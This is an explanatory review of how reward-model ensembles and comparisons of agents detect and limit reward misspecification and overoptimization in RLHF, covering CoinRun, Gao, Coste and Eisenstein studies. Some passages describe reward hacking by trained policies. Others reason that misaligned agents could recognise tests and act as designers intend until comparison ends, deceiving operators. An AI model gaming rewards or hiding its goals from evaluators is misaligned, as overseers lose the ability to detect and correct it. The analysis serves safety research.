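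An agent first recorded its play on ordinary levels, including which situations earned a reward. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, mostly by moving right, and recorded the first 50 steps of each without receiving any reward. From the two sets of recordings, ACE produced two reward functions that fitted the known rewards. One gave a high score for reaching the right end of the level, and the other for reaching the coin.

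Such a pair of reward functions can be used in two ways. A "prudent" agent maximizes their average and so pursues both goals. Alternatively, a person can look at one high-scoring image for each function and choose the function whose image shows the intended goal. Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent with the chosen function for another 100,000 steps on the test levels. They then measured how often this agent, the prudent agent and the standard agent got the coin on 50,000 new levels.

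| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin | Points above the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline that always moves or jumps right | 55.5% | 0 |
| Standard trained agent | 59.1% | 3.6 |
| Average of both reward functions | 65.4% | 9.9 |
| Reward function chosen by a person | 71.7% | 16.2 |

More than half the coins lie on the route to the right, so even a policy that ignores them collects many. The standard agent's small lead over the baseline may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava. A second agent, whose reward a human selected with one choice between two images, had a lead more than four times as large. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the far wall with the coin behind it, while the second agent turned back to collect it.

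The experiment meets several of the conditions for an alarm. The two hypotheses are about goals rather than individual actions, one of them clearly depends on the coin, and the person can choose between them before the final agent acts. It also shows that two hypotheses are enough if training makes them differ in the relevant way, whereas the agents from hundreds of ordinary training runs might all learn to move right.

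It is much less clear how far the result extends. ACE is proprietary, and the paper does not explain how ACE finds its two hypotheses, so outsiders can't check whether the method would work as well on a game its developers did not choose. Two of the five authors worked for Aligned AI, a company with a commercial interest in the method. The experiments cover only one game, in which both candidate goals are simple and visible in a picture. The best agent also missed the coin on 28% of levels, so the paper's claim to have solved the CoinRun problem seems too strong.

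Some of the improvement could come from extra practice on test levels, which the standard agent did not get. The practice was short compared with the 200 million steps of the original training, so its effect is probably small. A fairer comparison would give an agent with the "go right" reward the same practice.

Choosing the right goal may also be harder for a person in other settings. Choosing among eight candidate goals instead of two would still take little work, with a minimum of three yes-or-no answers. But the right goal has to be among the candidates, and the person has to recognize it. Friedl and colleagues describe a system that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the system may learn to predict what the engineer would say instead of whether the code works. These two goals lead to different judgments only on code with faults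 too subtle for the engineer to detect. An ensemble that contained both goals would disagree about that code, but the engineer could not tell which member was right. The disagreement would still be a reason not to run the code.

### Agents that recognize a comparison

Some people expect the problem to shrink as agents become more capable. An agent able to do science has to notice when its evidence fits several hypotheses and find a way to test them. When such an agent first met a coin in the middle of a CoinRun level, it would presumably see that its past rewards fit two goals. It could then try each goal or ask a person.

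This argument assumes that the agent is uncertain about its goal and is trying to learn the correct one. An agent that already pursues the right-hand end of the level could work out that its designers meant the coin and still keep running, because knowing what they intended does not by itself change what it pursues.

Comparing agents reveals different goals only if each agent acts on its own goal, and more capable agents might not, a difficulty that also doesn't arise with CoinRun agents. Langosco and colleagues warn that systems which competently pursue a wrong goal may deceive their operators as a means to that goal. If such agents knew they were being compared, and that disagreement would lead to retraining, each would have a reason to behave as the designers intended until the comparison was over. They would not need to communicate, because each could predict the expected answer separately.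 An ensemble with five different goals would then look the same as one whose members had all learned the right goal.

One response is to run many comparisons that look like ordinary use. Suppose two of five agents have wrong goals and each recognizes a test 90% of the time. If they recognize tests independently, at least one reveals its goal in 19% of tests, and the chance that neither does so in 20 tests is about 1.5%. Independence is doubtful, however, because agents with similar training are likely to notice the same clues, such as an artificial file name or an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave, in which case repeating the same kind of test adds very little.

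Another response is to compare the agents' internal features, which may be harder for an agent to control than its actions. But agents trained from different seeds can represent the same thing in different ways, so differences between their features don't necessarily indicate different goals. And if training has removed the feature that distinguishes two goals, as seems to have happened with the coin, examining the agent's internal state won't recover the feature.

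## How reward-model ensembles limit overoptimization

No simple program can score how helpful an answer is, so developers of language models usually train a reward model on human preferences. They then train another model, the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. If several reward models overrate different answers, their disagreement about an answer can signal that one of them is overrating it.

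### Learning a score from comparisons

People usually find it easier to choose the better of two answers than to grade each one consistently. The Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, turns such choices into scores. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\right)}} .$$

The probability P that a person prefers one response to another is 50% when their scores are equal, 73% when the first leads by 1 point, and 95% when it leads by 3. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize $-\log P$ of the choices people made.

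Only the difference between two scores affects the loss, so a reward model can add 10 to every score and fit the data just as well. If one ensemble member's scores are all shifted up by 10 points, the variance between members is large on every answer, even if they all rank the answers identically. The minimum of their scores would also almost never come from that member, so it would rarely affect the result. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, therefore adds a term to the loss that keeps each member's scores centered around zero, and warns that practitioners often overlook this step.

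### Choosing which comparisons to label

Researchers first used reward-model ensembles to choose which comparisons people should label. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between clips of one or two seconds. They trained three reward models on different resamples of the comparisons, normalized their scores and averaged them. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs of clips as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the three models' predictions varied most.

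*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) describes this measure as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of members that prefer the first clip. With three members, it is 0 if they all agree and 0.22 if one disagrees.

In some tasks, choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement did worse than choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues call the measure a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how much the models would learn from each answer. Counting votes can mislead. If two clips are equally good, one member may prefer the first with a probability of 0.51 and another with a probability of 0.49. The vote is split, but the mutual information is only about 0.0003 bits, so the models would learn almost nothing from a person's answer.

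Gleave and Irving had no more success with language models in 2022. Using ensemble uncertainty to choose which examples to label worked no better than choosing them at random. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that prompts with high disagreement may simply be longer or harder, so a fair test should compare them with other prompts that have the same initial scores.

When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the real task. In the table-tennis game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. This is reward hacking, in which an agent gets high reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal. New comparisons can correct such errors, but they require more human work.

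### Best-of-n and the KL penalty

Best-of-$n$ sampling is a simple way to optimize against a reward model. The policy generates $n$ answers to a prompt, and the system returns the one the reward model scores highest. The policy's weights don't change, but the returned answers follow a different distribution from the policy's ordinary answers. The KL divergence between the two distributions measures how strong the optimization is.

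To calculate it, let $u$ be the share of the policy's ordinary answers that score lower than a given answer. For an ordinary answer, $u$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ answers, it has density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is therefore

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n} .$$

This is 1.4 nats for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 8.4 for 12,500. Each further nat takes about 2.7 times as many answers, so the method soon requires a lot of compute.

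Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights instead. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), repeatedly samples answers and makes small changes to the weights that raise the score. Developers often subtract a KL penalty for moving away from the initial policy $\pi_0$, so that the policy $\pi$ maximizes the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} .$$

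The best policy under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. If $\beta = 1$, a 3-point lead in score multiplies an answer's probability relative to another's by about 20. If $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about ten trillion, so almost any error in the scores can dominate the policy's behavior.

### A gold model in place of people

Overoptimization means optimizing against a reward model until its score rises while true quality falls. Measuring this with people would take a huge number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judgement with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. Next, they trained proxy models with 3 million to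 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. Finally, they optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

The gold score first rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and the initial policy's score set to 0, two simple curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - c\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - c\log d) .$$

The constants $a$ and $c$ depend on the optimization method and the proxy. The first curve peaks at $d = a/2c$ and returns to 0 at twice that distance, so the whole gain is lost at four times the KL divergence of the peak. On the second curve, it is lost at about 7.4 times. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then confirmed its prediction with up to 60,000 answers.

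Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold score to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in training, for example, the proxy may reward length far beyond the point where it helps. Ensemble members are more likely to disagree on such out-of-distribution inputs. Random errors in the proxy's scores cannot explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise of equal variance, half the variance in proxy scores would be noise, and the expected gold score would rise by half a point for every point of proxy score. It would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would never fall.

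Larger proxy reward models and more training data reduced overoptimization. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings. Larger policies gained less from optimization than smaller ones, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

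Gao and colleagues found no clear law for the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one in which the gain grows roughly with $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence the policy may use. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It implies that developers should let $K$ grow only with the logarithm of $M$.

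In their theoretical model, each possible answer has an independent Gaussian quality with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $p$ of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. The gain in quality is then at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\left\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\right\}} .$$

If $p$ is 1% and $K$ is large, a hundredfold increase in comparisons, from 10,000 to a million, raises this limit by only about 37%, from $3.3\sigma$ to $4.5\sigma$. The limit applies however the comparisons are used, so an ensemble trained on the same comparisons can't exceed it either. It doesn't account for pretraining, which also helps real reward models score answers nobody has compared.

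A gold model can reveal a proxy's errors only relative to itself, so it cannot show where human labels differ from what people want, for instance because labellers chose an answer that only looked right. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may make correlated errors, so a proxy could match a gold model better than it would match people.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Let $R_1, \dots, R_k$ be the scores that $k$ reward models give to the same answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining them. Mean optimization uses their average,

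$$\bar R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R_i .$$

Worst-case optimization uses the minimum, $\min_i R_i$. Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple of the variance,

$$\bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(R_i-\bar R\right)^2 ,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose three reward models score two answers.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
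|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| B | 5.0, 3.0, −1.0 | 2.33 | −1.0 | −0.78 |

B scores higher under the mean, while A scores higher under the other two rules. B might be excellent and the third model wrong about it. But a search through thousands of answers will turn up many that one or two models overrate, and taking the mean tends to select them. The variance rule selects A in this example for any weight above about 0.054.

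The minimum of the members' scores overrates an answer only if every member overrates it. Using the minimum leaves no weight to tune, but changing the number of members has a similar effect. If the members' errors are independent and Gaussian, the expected minimum is 0.85 standard deviations below the true score with three members and 1.16 below it with five.

Oddly, the variance rule can lower an answer's combined score when one model scores that answer higher. If the first model raises its score for B from 5 to 9, the mean rises to 3.67, but the variance penalty grows by more, so the combined score falls from −0.78 to −4.78. Under the minimum rule, B's score stays at −1.

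### What Coste and colleagues found

Coste and colleagues tested the rules in Gao and colleagues' set-up, using public models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model 7 billion, and the proxies 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members, fine-tuned from one pretrained network on the same labels for about 46,000 prompts. The members differed only in the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the data.

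Human labellers typically agree on only 60% to 75% of comparisons. To imitate this disagreement, Coste and colleagues trained some ensembles on the gold model's labels after reversing 25% of them, and others on the original labels.

The best-of-$n$ tests used up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, all three rules ended with gold scores about 30% higher than the average for single reward models with clean labels, and about 75% higher with noisy ones. The paper's abstract gives a figure of up to 70%. The mean showed overoptimization when the labels were noisy, but the minimum and the variance rule showed none with either kind of label.

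Those percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary. Coste and colleagues also report win rates, the share of prompts on which the gold model gives a higher score to the answer obtained with the ensemble than to the one obtained with a single reward model. With noisy labels, the 75% improvement in score corresponds to a win rate of only about 58%, where 50% would mean no improvement. The next table gives more win rates for ensembles trained on noisy labels.

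| Proxy size and optimization method | Mean | Variance rule |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million, best-of-$n$ | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 44 million, best-of-$n$ | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| 1.3 billion, best-of-$n$ | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 7 million, PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion, PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Most of the improvement in best-of-$n$ came from simple averaging, and the penalty for disagreement added at most 3.6 points, compared with 7 or 8 points in PPO. One likely reason is that best-of-$n$ can only choose among answers the initial policy would write, whereas PPO can move the policy towards answers it would almost never have written, on which the reward models are less reliable.

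The changes in disagreement fit this explanation. During PPO with noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew to about two and a half times its starting value when the policy maximized the mean reward, but rose by only about 20% under the variance rule with a weight of 0.1. The policy trained on the mean evidently moved towards answers on which the reward models disagreed.

In PPO, both pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization and improved the final score, but preventing overoptimization also required a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. This small penalty did not noticeably reduce performance. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, which substantially lowered the final score. In a longer run of 10,000 steps with noisy labels, the ensembles with the small penalty stayed close to their best performance.

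This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty acts like early stopping. With a single reward model, a penalty strong enough to stop the policy before quality falls also stops it before quality has improved much. An ensemble delays the fall, so a much weaker penalty is enough.

Ensembles of four or five reward models did clearly better than ensembles of three in most tests, with little difference between four and five. The weight of the variance penalty mattered little within a reasonable range. Error on held-out comparisons did not predict which reward models were vulnerable to overoptimization, so a developer couldn't have got the same benefit by picking the single model with the lowest error. In one case, the model with the highest held-out loss was the one that did not suffer overoptimization.

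When Coste and colleagues asked for the airport nearest to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model gave a long answer that repeatedly called the airport a major hub. Policies trained with the pessimistic ensemble rules gave shorter answers, but one still placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is a short drive south.

The experiments do not show whether one larger reward model would do as well as an ensemble, an objection Abe and colleagues raise against ensembles in general. Coste and colleagues used five proxies of 44 million parameters each, 220 million in total, but did not train one 220-million-parameter proxy for comparison. They argue that fine-tuning five copies of an existing network takes much less compute than pretraining a larger one. Ensembles also helped when each member had 1.3 billion parameters, almost as many as the policy.

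Later work has extended the minimum rule to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The trained policy implies a score for each answer, proportional to the logarithm of the answer's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the initial policy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) trains several policies on different parts of the data and uses the lowest of their implied scores. It first adjusts each score by subtracting the policy's average score on answers to the same prompt in the rest of the data, because the zero point of each policy's scores is arbitrary.

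### One formula for all three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the minimum and the variance rule are special or approximate cases of one formula. They represent uncertainty about an answer's reward as a probability distribution $p(r)$. For an ensemble, $p$ puts equal weight on each member's score.

Now imagine an adversary who wants the expected reward to be low and may replace $p$ with another distribution $Q$, but pays $b$ times the KL divergence between them. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach,

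$$\tilde r = \min_Q\left\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + b\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p)\right\} .$$

To solve this, let $C = \mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{-r/b}\right]$ and define a distribution $Q^*(r) = p(r)\,e^{-r/b}/C$, which shifts weight towards low rewards. Writing out $\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q^*)$ and rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + b\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, p) = b\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, Q^*) - b\log C .$$

The last term does not depend on $Q$, and the KL divergence on the right is never negative and is zero when $Q = Q^*$. The minimum is therefore

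$$\tilde r = -b\log\mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{-r/b}\right] .$$

For large $b$, expanding the exponential and the logarithm gives

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2b} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6b^2} - \cdots ,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the reward, and $\kappa_3$ measures how lopsided the distribution is. The first two terms are the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2b)$. If the distribution is Gaussian, all the later terms are zero and the variance rule is exact. As $b$ grows, the variance term vanishes too and only the mean remains.

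For small $b$, the lowest score dominates the average inside the logarithm. With $k$ members, $\tilde r$ lies between the lowest score and that score plus $b\log k$, so it tends to the lowest score as $b$ approaches zero.

The table applies the formula to answer B from the example, with its scores of 5, 3 and −1.

| $b$ | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/(2$b$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.01 | 2.02 |
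| 5 | 1.69 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.08 | −0.78 |
| 0.5 | −0.45 | −3.89 |
| 0.1 | −0.89 | −28.78 |

Answer A scores almost exactly 2 in most of these cases, so the exact formula prefers A once $b$ falls below about 9.5. The approximation is good when $b$ is large compared with the spread of the scores. When $b$ is small, the approximation falls below −1, the lowest score any member gave, which no reweighting of the members could produce. Raising one member's score can lower the result under the variance rule, but never under the exact formula.

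The right rule therefore depends on how much one trusts the distribution $p$. Hahami and colleagues recommend the mean when $b$ is large, because the rules then give nearly the same result, and the minimum when the reward models might be arbitrarily wrong. The minimum uses only the lowest score, so it is a poor choice for ensembles that are small or whose members are too similar. The variance rule suits scores with a roughly Gaussian distribution.

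Hahami and colleagues also suggest setting $b$ by default to $\beta$, the coefficient of the policy's KL penalty, so that developers don't have to tune $\lambda$ separately. This is hard to justify, because $b$ limits how far the reward may differ from what the ensemble predicts, while $\beta$ limits how far the policy may move. They acknowledge that the two need not be equal. In Coste and colleagues' PPO experiments, the KL penalty of 0.01 would imply a variance weight of 50, a hundred times the 0.5 used in their main tests. The default can't be applied to best-of-$n$, which has no KL coefficient.

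A more basic assumption is that the spread of the scores reflects the reward models' epistemic uncertainty. A variance estimated from only five scores is also imprecise, with a typical error of about 71% of the true value even if the scores are Gaussian. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as the default for small ensembles, because skew and other details of the distribution are even harder to estimate. Their advice seems reasonable only when $b$ is large enough to keep the result above the minimum. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments, so nobody has shown that the exact formula produces better policies than Coste and colleagues' rules.

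Uncertainty about the reward does not by itself justify pessimism. Hahami and colleagues derive a second formula, $b\log\mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{r/b}\right]$, by treating $e^{r/b}$ as the probability that an answer is optimal and averaging over the uncertain reward. This formula raises an answer's score when the members disagree. With $b = 1$, answer B scores 4.03 under this formula and 0.08 under the pessimistic one. The argument for pessimism is that optimization acts somewhat like the adversary, since it selects for answers whose scores are too high. But the adversary can only reweight the members' scores, so if every member overrates an answer, the pessimistic score will also be too high.

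## Where reward-model ensembles still fail

Combining reward models protects against answers that only some of them overrate. In the earlier example, three models scored answers A and B. Suppose they also score a worthless answer, C, and all three overrate it.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |
| B | 5.0, 3.0, −1.0 | 2.33 | −1.0 | −0.78 |
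| C | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 | 4.00 | 3.9 | 4.00 |

All three rules select C. A heavier penalty on variance wouldn't put A ahead, because A and C have the same variance. Hahami and colleagues' exact formula also selects C, since the formula's result always lies between the lowest score and the mean.

### Twenty-five reward models per task

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how often optimization finds answers like C in three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news articles without factual errors. The reward models for the first two tasks learned from human preferences rather than a gold model's labels, and those for the third learned to judge whether one text follows from another.

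The researchers pretrained T5, a Google text model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Runs of the same size differed only in the pretraining seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of web text. The researchers then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task, with different fine-tuning seeds. This produced 25 reward models per task and size, from which they could build ensembles of five whose members differed in pretraining seed or only in fine-tuning seed.

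The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The 3-billion-parameter models for Reddit summaries had an average accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more in best-of-$n$ sampling. When a reward model selected the summary it scored highest out of 64, that score averaged 2.88, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary summary. Other reward models with the same pretraining seed gave the selected summaries 2.63 on average, and those with a different seed gave them 2.35. The gain over an ordinary summary was therefore 89% as large when scored by models with the same pretraining seed, and 76% as large when scored by models with a different one. Two models selected the same summary 43% of the time if they shared a pretraining seed and 26% if they did not.

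The disagreement grew during reinforcement learning on the Reddit task, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining seeds. Pretraining evidently determines part of how a reward model scores unfamiliar text. So if researchers train a policy against one reward model and measure reward hacking with another built on the same pretraining, they will miss some of the errors that the policy exploits.

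### What separate pretraining gains

Eisenstein and colleagues fine-tuned a larger T5 model on the same preferences to judge the results. The next table shows how often this model scored the best-of-$n$ answer higher than an ordinary answer from the initial policy. The ensembles use the mean of five scores, with $n = 64$ for Reddit summaries and $n = 32$ for the assistant.

| Task and reward-model size | One model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
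|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Reddit, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| Reddit, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Assistant, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Assistant, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Assistant, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Both kinds of ensemble beat a single model the size of one member, and separate pretraining always helped more. Coste and colleagues had not compared ensembles with one larger reward model, but these figures allow a rough comparison. On Reddit summaries, a single 3-billion-parameter model did as well as five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models, which total 3.85 billion. On the assistant task, the five smaller models were 1.3 points better. A larger model is therefore a serious alternative to an ensemble for best-of-$n$, although the judge is a large T5 model and may be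 biased toward the choices of models closer to it in size.

Reinforcement learning moves the policy further than best-of-$n$ does. This table gives the judge's average score on Reddit summaries after training with progressively weaker KL penalties. The ensembles again use the mean rule.

| Reward models | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.03 | Penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 770 million | 0.76 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
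| Five fine-tuning seeds, 770 million | 0.78 | 1.66 | 1.56 |
| Five pretraining seeds, 770 million | 0.86 | 1.85 | 2.04 |
| One, 220 million | −0.40 | −0.46 | −1.78 |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, 220 million | −0.39 | −0.46 | −1.31 |
| Five pretraining seeds, 220 million | −0.37 | −0.34 | −0.82 |

When the reward models had 770 million parameters, the single model and the ensemble with a shared pretraining run were overoptimized at the weakest KL penalty, but the separately pretrained ensemble was not. That ensemble also beat a single 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 1.73 at the same penalty. With 220-million-parameter reward models, quality fell with every ensemble. The researchers therefore reach a more negative conclusion than Coste and colleagues, whose pessimistic ensembles avoided overoptimization with a small KL penalty.

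The judge may also make the results look too good, because it was trained on the same preferences as the reward models and could share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore used PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on this preference data, to compare answers from the policies trained with the largest reward models. PaLM 2 also preferred the ensembles to single models, but it revealed more reward hacking, preferring the policies' answers less often as the policies moved away from their starting point.

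On the news task, ensembles helped only a little, and separate pretraining made hardly any difference. The researchers suspect that every reward model led the policy to the same easy strategy of writing very short summaries.

### Lists, padding and missing numbers

Eisenstein and colleagues compared policies trained against each of five separately pretrained reward models with a policy trained against the mean of the five models' rewards. They identified five kinds of reward hacking that the ensemble failed to prevent.

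After the assistant was trained against the ensemble, roughly 50% of its answers were lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. For example, someone who asks which villain in a novel is the most frightening might receive a list of villains.

The Reddit summaries doubled in length, as did the longest passage copied from the original post. As the policy copied more of each post, it did less summarizing. In the preference data, people had favored summaries that were slightly longer and copied slightly more, and training greatly exaggerated both tendencies.

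The news summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. For example, an article might report that a 37-year-old former footballer faces charges over events between 2008 and 2014. A summary that says only that a former footballer appeared in court is consistent with the article and has no age or dates to get wrong, but it leaves out much of what a reader wants to know.

A new pretraining seed can't remove a pattern from the preference data, so it is unsurprising that all the reward models learned to reward length and copying. It is less clear why they favored lists, since lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. The evidence that the reward models shared this error is also weaker, because only three of the five individual models drove the share of lists to around 50%. If the other two gave lists lower scores, using the ensemble's minimum score might have limited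 the use of lists, but this experiment used only the mean.

### Why optimization finds shared errors

A simple model shows how a search selects for errors that the members have in common. Write the score that member $i$ gives to an answer $y$ as

$$R_i(y) = q(y) + s(y) + e_i(y),$$

where $q$ is the answer's true quality, $s$ is an error that all members share, and $e_i$ is the member's own error. Suppose these terms are independent and Gaussian across answers, with variances $\sigma_q^2$, $\sigma_s^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$. The average score of $k$ members then has variance

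$$V = \sigma_q^2 + \sigma_s^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{k}.$$

If a search finds an answer whose average score is $t$ points above normal, the expected gain in true quality is $t\sigma_q^2/V$. The shared error accounts for $t\sigma_s^2/V$ and the members' own errors for $t\sigma_e^2/(kV)$.

Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, and the error shared by all the reward models and each model's own error both have a variance of 0.5. With one reward model, a one-point gain in reward is made up of 0.50 points of quality, 0.25 of shared error and 0.25 of the model's own error. With an ensemble of five, these become 0.63, 0.31 and 0.06. The ensemble improves the answers, but shared error now makes up five sixths of the gain that comes from error, up from half.

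In this model, errors are no larger on strange answers than on ordinary ones, so it understates the danger. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way. Eisenstein and colleagues expect Monte Carlo dropout to have the same weakness, and recommend research on methods that account for an answer's distance from the preference data.

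Suppose people compared summaries of 20 to 50 words and slightly preferred the longer ones. Three reward models learn to add 0.028, 0.030 and 0.032 points per word. A 500-word summary then scores 14, 15 and 16. The models disagree more about it than about a 50-word summary, but even the lowest score is ten times as high. Under the minimum rule, adding words always raises the score. The variance rule with a weight of 0.5 stops rewarding length only at 11,250 words. So disagreement can rise on a bad answer and still be far too small to stop the policy from producing it.

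### How weakly disagreement tracks error

Reward models may disagree for reasons that have little to do with error, even before a policy starts to exploit them. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, using small versions of Gopher, a DeepMind language model. They gave each ensemble member a new random final layer and fine-tuned the whole network on human comparisons of summaries. For each member, they also randomly counted each comparison twice or left it out, with equal probability.

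Human choices don't reveal the true probability that a person prefers one summary to another, so the researchers trained one reward model on the full dataset and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They then drew labels from those probabilities, trained ensembles on part of the data, and measured each ensemble's error as the KL divergence between its predictions and the first model's.

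The rank correlation between this error and the variance of the members' predictions was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42 members. At 0.36, disagreement explains about 13% of the variation in the ranking of errors. Larger ensembles and larger models did somewhat better. Resampling the data seemed to help slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Disagreement within the ensembles was a poor guide to which predictions were wrong, even though their average predictions were well calibrated on real human choices. A developer who checked only calibration could therefore mistakenly conclude that the uncertainty estimates were good.

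Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. They describe a conflict between two ways of saving labels. Fine-tuning needs few labels because the network stays close to its pretrained state, but this also leaves little room for the members to differ. They suggest pretraining several language models or using ensembles of thousands of members, which they think might be enough if the trend continued.

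They did not test this explanation. The later experiments with different pretraining seeds support it, because separate pretraining increases disagreement and improves the optimized answers, but they did not measure whether disagreement tracks error any better. The correlation might also differ on other tasks, since only summaries were tested. As with a gold model, mistakes that the substitute shared with the ensemble did not count as errors.

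### Cheaper ensembles

Because separate pretraining is so expensive, most proposals go in the other direction and make the members share more.

| Design | What a developer keeps for five members | What differs between members |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pretraining | Five networks from five pretraining runs | Starting weights, pretraining text and fine-tuning |
| Separate fine-tuning | Five networks from one pretraining run | Fine-tuning |
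| Adapters | One network and five small sets of added weights | The added weights |
| Several heads | One network and five small final layers | The final layers |
| Weight averaging | One merged network | Nothing, after merging |

*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) uses an ensemble of three linear heads on one backbone and takes the lowest of their scores. Each head needs only a few thousand weights, so the ensemble has about 1.3 billion parameters, compared with 3.9 billion for three separate reward models of the same size.

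A 6.7-billion-parameter gold model scored a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO. With a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell. Averaged over three seeds, the three heads reduced this overoptimization about as well as three separate reward models did. The heads needed one pass through the preference data, while each separate model was given three. The paper claims that the heads use much less memory and time but gives few figures.

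The result doesn't show why the method worked, because disagreement among the heads wasn't measured. Part of the improvement may come from taking the minimum of several slightly noisy scores. The result also doesn't show that the heads can replace separately pretrained models, because the members of the full ensemble in this comparison seem to have shared their pretraining too.

With a frozen backbone and weight decay, each dataset has only one best linear head, so linear heads trained to convergence on the same comparisons end up identical. *RewardUQ* uses small multi-layer heads and penalizes each head for moving away from its random starting weights. This keeps the heads different, but how much they disagree then depends partly on the penalty strength the developer chooses. The heads also can't recover information that the frozen backbone has discarded.

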